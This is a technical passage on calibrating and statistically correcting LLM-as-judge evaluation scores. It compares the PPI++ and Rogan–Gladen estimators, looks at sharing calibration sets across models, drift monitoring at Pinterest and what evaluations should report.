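How the evaluator draws the calibration set matters as much as its size. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) measured one judge's kappa on two sets of cases from a system that turns questions into database queries. Kappa was 0.42 on 200 random cases and 0.04 on 234 cases that the judge had flagged. Part of that gap probably arises because kappa also depends on the mix of cases. But an evaluator who calibrated only on flagged cases or user complaints would still get the wrong error rates for ordinary outputs.

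### Precision or robustness?

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the corrections when the calibration set is a random sample of the outputs under test. They proved that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that for pass-or-fail grades no standard method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best weight. In simulations with a J of 0.2, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

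They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using about 41 to 49 human votes per comparison for calibration. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, so wide that they give almost no information. The same human votes without a judge would give an interval about 0.25 wide. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46, so using them didn't narrow the interval even with the best correction.

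A simple formula shows how much a judge can contribute. With the best weight, the variance from human grades alone shrinks by a factor of

1 − *φ*² × *n*/(*n* + *m*)

where *φ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the worked example *φ*² is 0.5, so the experts' 200 grades are worth about 370. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. At those values, 100 human grades are worth at most 167 and 125. Arawjo's software refuses to calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human grades. That is a bare minimum, because 15 grades alone leave a margin of about 25 points.

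Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator, though it is less precise, because it still works when the mix of correct and incorrect outputs differs from that in the calibration set. Suppose the judge in the worked example grades a much weaker model, whose true score is 30%, with the same error rates. It passes 41% of that model's outputs. On the old calibration set, the judge overstated scores by two points, so PPI with a weight of 1 gives 39%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives the correct score, (0.41 + 0.80 − 1)/0.7 = 30%.

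So the better choice depends on where the human grades come from. If they are a random sample of the outputs under test, PPI++ is more precise. If they come from somewhere else, only the Rogan–Gladen estimator can be right, and only if the judge's error rates are the same in both places.

### Can several models share a calibration set?

Evaluators would save a lot of work if they could calibrate a judge once and then grade each new model without further human help. Lee and colleagues prove that reusing the calibration is valid if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an output is correct. They argue that this assumption is reasonable when the judge and its prompt stay the same, but acknowledge that an output's length or style could also affect the verdict.

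When two models share a calibration set, the corrected difference between them is simply

(*p̂*₂ − *p̂*₁) / J

When J is positive, applying the same correction to both versions can enlarge the measured difference between them but cannot reverse it. In the earlier example of a real drop that looked like an improvement, the old version's true score was 70% and the new one's was 66%, but the judge's scores were 69% and 73%. Calibrating on the old version alone increases the false gain from 4 points to 5.7. Calibrating on each version separately recovers the true scores.

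Fiedler tested the assumption on four subjects from MMLU-Pro. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key replaced human grades. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration. For the shared correction, Fiedler calibrated the judge on Qwen's answers and applied the resulting error rates to both models, as an evaluator might when comparing a new model with an existing one.

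With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's were:

| | Biology (95% interval) | Maths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **True difference** | **+0.048** | **+0.003** |
| Raw judge scores | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) |
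| PPI++, separate | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |

Gemma was better than Qwen in biology, but its raw score was well below Qwen's because the judge marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct and only 75% of Gemma's. Applying the same correction to both models more than doubled the error. Applying a separate Rogan–Gladen correction to each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval is too wide to be useful.

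PPI++ gave an estimate in the right direction with the same number of labels as the shared correction, though its interval also excludes the true value. That miss may be mostly chance. The method is close to unbiased when the calibration questions are a random sample, as they were here, and with such a poor judge it relies mainly on those questions. If they happened to suit Gemma, the estimate would be too high whichever judge graded the answers. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave nearly the same figure, +0.137.

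As in the tests by Tu and colleagues, some of the judge's apparent errors may be justified rejections of bad reasoning.

The maths result is more worrying in practice, because the usual check raised no alarm. Fiedler recommends comparing J between the models before sharing a calibration set. In maths J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included 0. Yet the shared correction still reported a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically equal. Fiedler's formula for the bias shows why. If ΔSe and ΔSp are the new model's sensitivity and specificity minus those of the model used for calibration, the new model's corrected score is wrong by

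(*θ* × ΔSe − (1 − *θ*) × ΔSp) / J

Here *θ* is the new model's true score and J comes from the calibration model. In maths both error rates differed by six points, which made Gemma's score about five points too low.

The same formula shows that comparing J alone isn't enough. If the judge's sensitivity is ten points higher for the new model and its specificity is ten points lower, J is the same for both models, but the new model's score comes out 14 points too high when J is 0.7. Evaluators should compare sensitivity and specificity separately. In maths, that would have caught the problem with Mistral Large as the judge, where the interval for the difference in sensitivity excluded 0, but not with the other judge.

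A comparison can also look right by accident. In law, Mistral Large's raw scores gave a difference of +0.025 between the two models' accuracies, almost exactly the true +0.026, but only because they overstated both accuracies by about 39 points and the errors cancelled.

Fiedler's results show that the assumption behind Lee and colleagues' proof can fail badly for ordinary models and judges, though they don't contradict the proof. Testing the assumption takes human grades for each model, which uses up much of the saving. Fiedler accepts sharing error rates across models once an evaluator has found them stable for a particular judge and set of models. That helps with repeated tests of those models, but a new version could still behave differently.

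*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses past human and judge comparisons to estimate how each judge's preferences depend on features such as length and formatting, then adjusts for those features when the judge compares a new model with older ones. No person has to grade the new model. This should help if the new model differs from the older ones in ways that the features capture, but probably not if its reasons are persuasive in some new way.

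For a comparison between two versions, the safest design is to have experts grade both versions on the same calibration cases and apply PPI++ to the differences. This still requires many expert grades. If the experts' verdicts differ between versions on 17% of cases, grading 200 cases for both versions gives a margin of error of about 5.7 points. Even a judge good enough to halve the variance would reduce the margin only to about 4 points.

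### Extending the correction to reason match

The methods above were developed for scores in general, and applying them to reason match is an unpublished extrapolation. The formulas apply directly to a match-or-mismatch verdict if a match is treated as a correct output.

Experts need to read only the explanations that came with correct decisions. Suppose a model detects 175 of 250 faults, or 70%, and the corrected match rate among those detections is 68%, plus or minus 10 points. The joint rate is the share of all 250 faults that the model detected and gave a matching explanation for. Here it is 70% × 68%, or about 48%, plus or minus 7 points.

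Saving human graders' time matters because checking an explanation may mean reading a whole function or court judgment. A judge given a specific reference may help a lot. In the vulnerability study by Lu and colleagues, the audit implied a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 99%. With those rates and plenty of judge verdicts, each human grade would add about as much precision as three human grades used alone, even with the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

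Partial scores, such as the share of reference reasons that a model found, suit PPI better because it needs only the experts' average score and the judge's average score on the same explanations. Extending the Rogan–Gladen approach to these scores, as Lee and colleagues describe, requires a separate error rate for every way of confusing one grade with another. With five grades, there are already 20 rates to estimate.

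Sharing a calibration set is probably riskier for reasons than for decisions, because a judge that reads explanations can react to each model's style.

Correcting scores is harder when human graders disagree, because both corrections treat the human grade as the truth. If one lawyer would accept 70% of a model's explanations and another 55%, the corrected score will be close to 70% or 55%, depending on who graded the calibration set. The confidence interval won't reflect the 15-point disagreement. It makes sense to have both lawyers grade the same explanations and to report a corrected score based on each lawyer's grades.

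An incomplete reference has a similar effect. Suppose 70% of a model's explanations are sound, but a tenth of the sound ones give a valid reason that the reference omits. If the experts follow the reference strictly, they will pass at most 63%, and a perfect correction will reproduce that figure, so the evaluator has to add such reasons to the reference before estimating the judge's error rates.

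### Checking for drift

A calibration set can go out of date when the judge, the policy or the outputs change. Rerunning the judge on an old set shows whether the judge has changed, but checking whether it has become less accurate on what models write now requires new human grades of current outputs.

Dobi and colleagues describe a system at Pinterest that estimates how often users see forbidden content and runs such checks continuously. Its language model labels posts rather than another model's outputs, but the problem is the same. Each day, people check a random subsample of the labelled posts. The company also tests the model on sets of posts labelled by policy experts, and renews these sets to catch changes in the policy, the content or the model. It fixes the model version where possible and repeats the test before any update.

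The tests are necessary because good models can make quite different mistakes. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4 percentage points more of the violations than a single human reviewer did, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 points fewer. Switching from Gemini to Claude without a new calibration set could make it look as if what users see had improved a lot.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share of violations, or when the bias is nearly as large as the smallest change the system needs to detect. If the measured share suddenly rises, the model labels the same posts again and experts check the ones that influenced the result most. If they find that the model's errors caused the rise, Pinterest estimates the model's error rates again and corrects the figures for the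 affected days.

This makes sense for rare violations, because a correction based on a poorly known false positive rate could add more error than it removes. Even if the judge wrongly flagged none of 3,000 harmless posts, its false positive rate could still be 0.1%. Dobi and colleagues therefore plan their human checks around harmless posts rather than violations.

A check on a small sample can miss a large change in a judge's error rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 80% to 70%, an evaluator needs about 290 incorrect outputs in each round. An evaluator who checks 50 outputs a month would need many months to collect that many.

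Human grading also can't stop once a judge has proved reliable. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) includes a theorem to this effect for systems that keep ranking models as new votes arrive, though a good judge lets such a system use human grading less often.

### What to report

Few papers report enough for readers to make these corrections themselves. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers included any statistics. Many authors instead report high agreement between the judge and people, then run significance tests on the raw judge scores. In Arawjo's simulations, this produced too many false findings, and for many agreement measures the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent judge's scores have little random variation, so its bias is more likely to produce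 a statistically significant result.

Fiedler offers a checklist for judge-based evaluations. Adapted to decisions with reasons, a report should state

- the raw score, the corrected score and the correction used, separately for decisions and reasons;
- how many outputs people graded, how the evaluator chose them, which model versions they came from, and whether the graders could see the judge's verdict;
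- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each version, with intervals and the counts behind them;
- what the confidence interval covers, in particular whether it includes uncertainty about the judge's error rates;
- for a comparison, whether the versions shared a calibration set, and how far sensitivity and specificity differed between them;
- how often the experts disagreed, and how the evaluator handled valid reasons missing from the reference;
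- the exact judge version, prompt and references, and the date of the last human check.

Most of this fits in a few lines for the worked example: "The judge passed 65% of 2,000 outputs. The corrected score is 62% (95% interval 57% to 67%, PPI++). It is based on 200 random outputs from the same version, which experts graded without seeing the judge's verdicts. Sensitivity was 108/120 (83% to 94%) and specificity was 64/80 (70% to 87%)."

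If J is low or the error rates clearly differ between versions, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of searching for the estimator that gives the most favourable result. In the biology test, an evaluator could fairly have reported that the judge graded Gemma's answers too unreliably to show which model was better.
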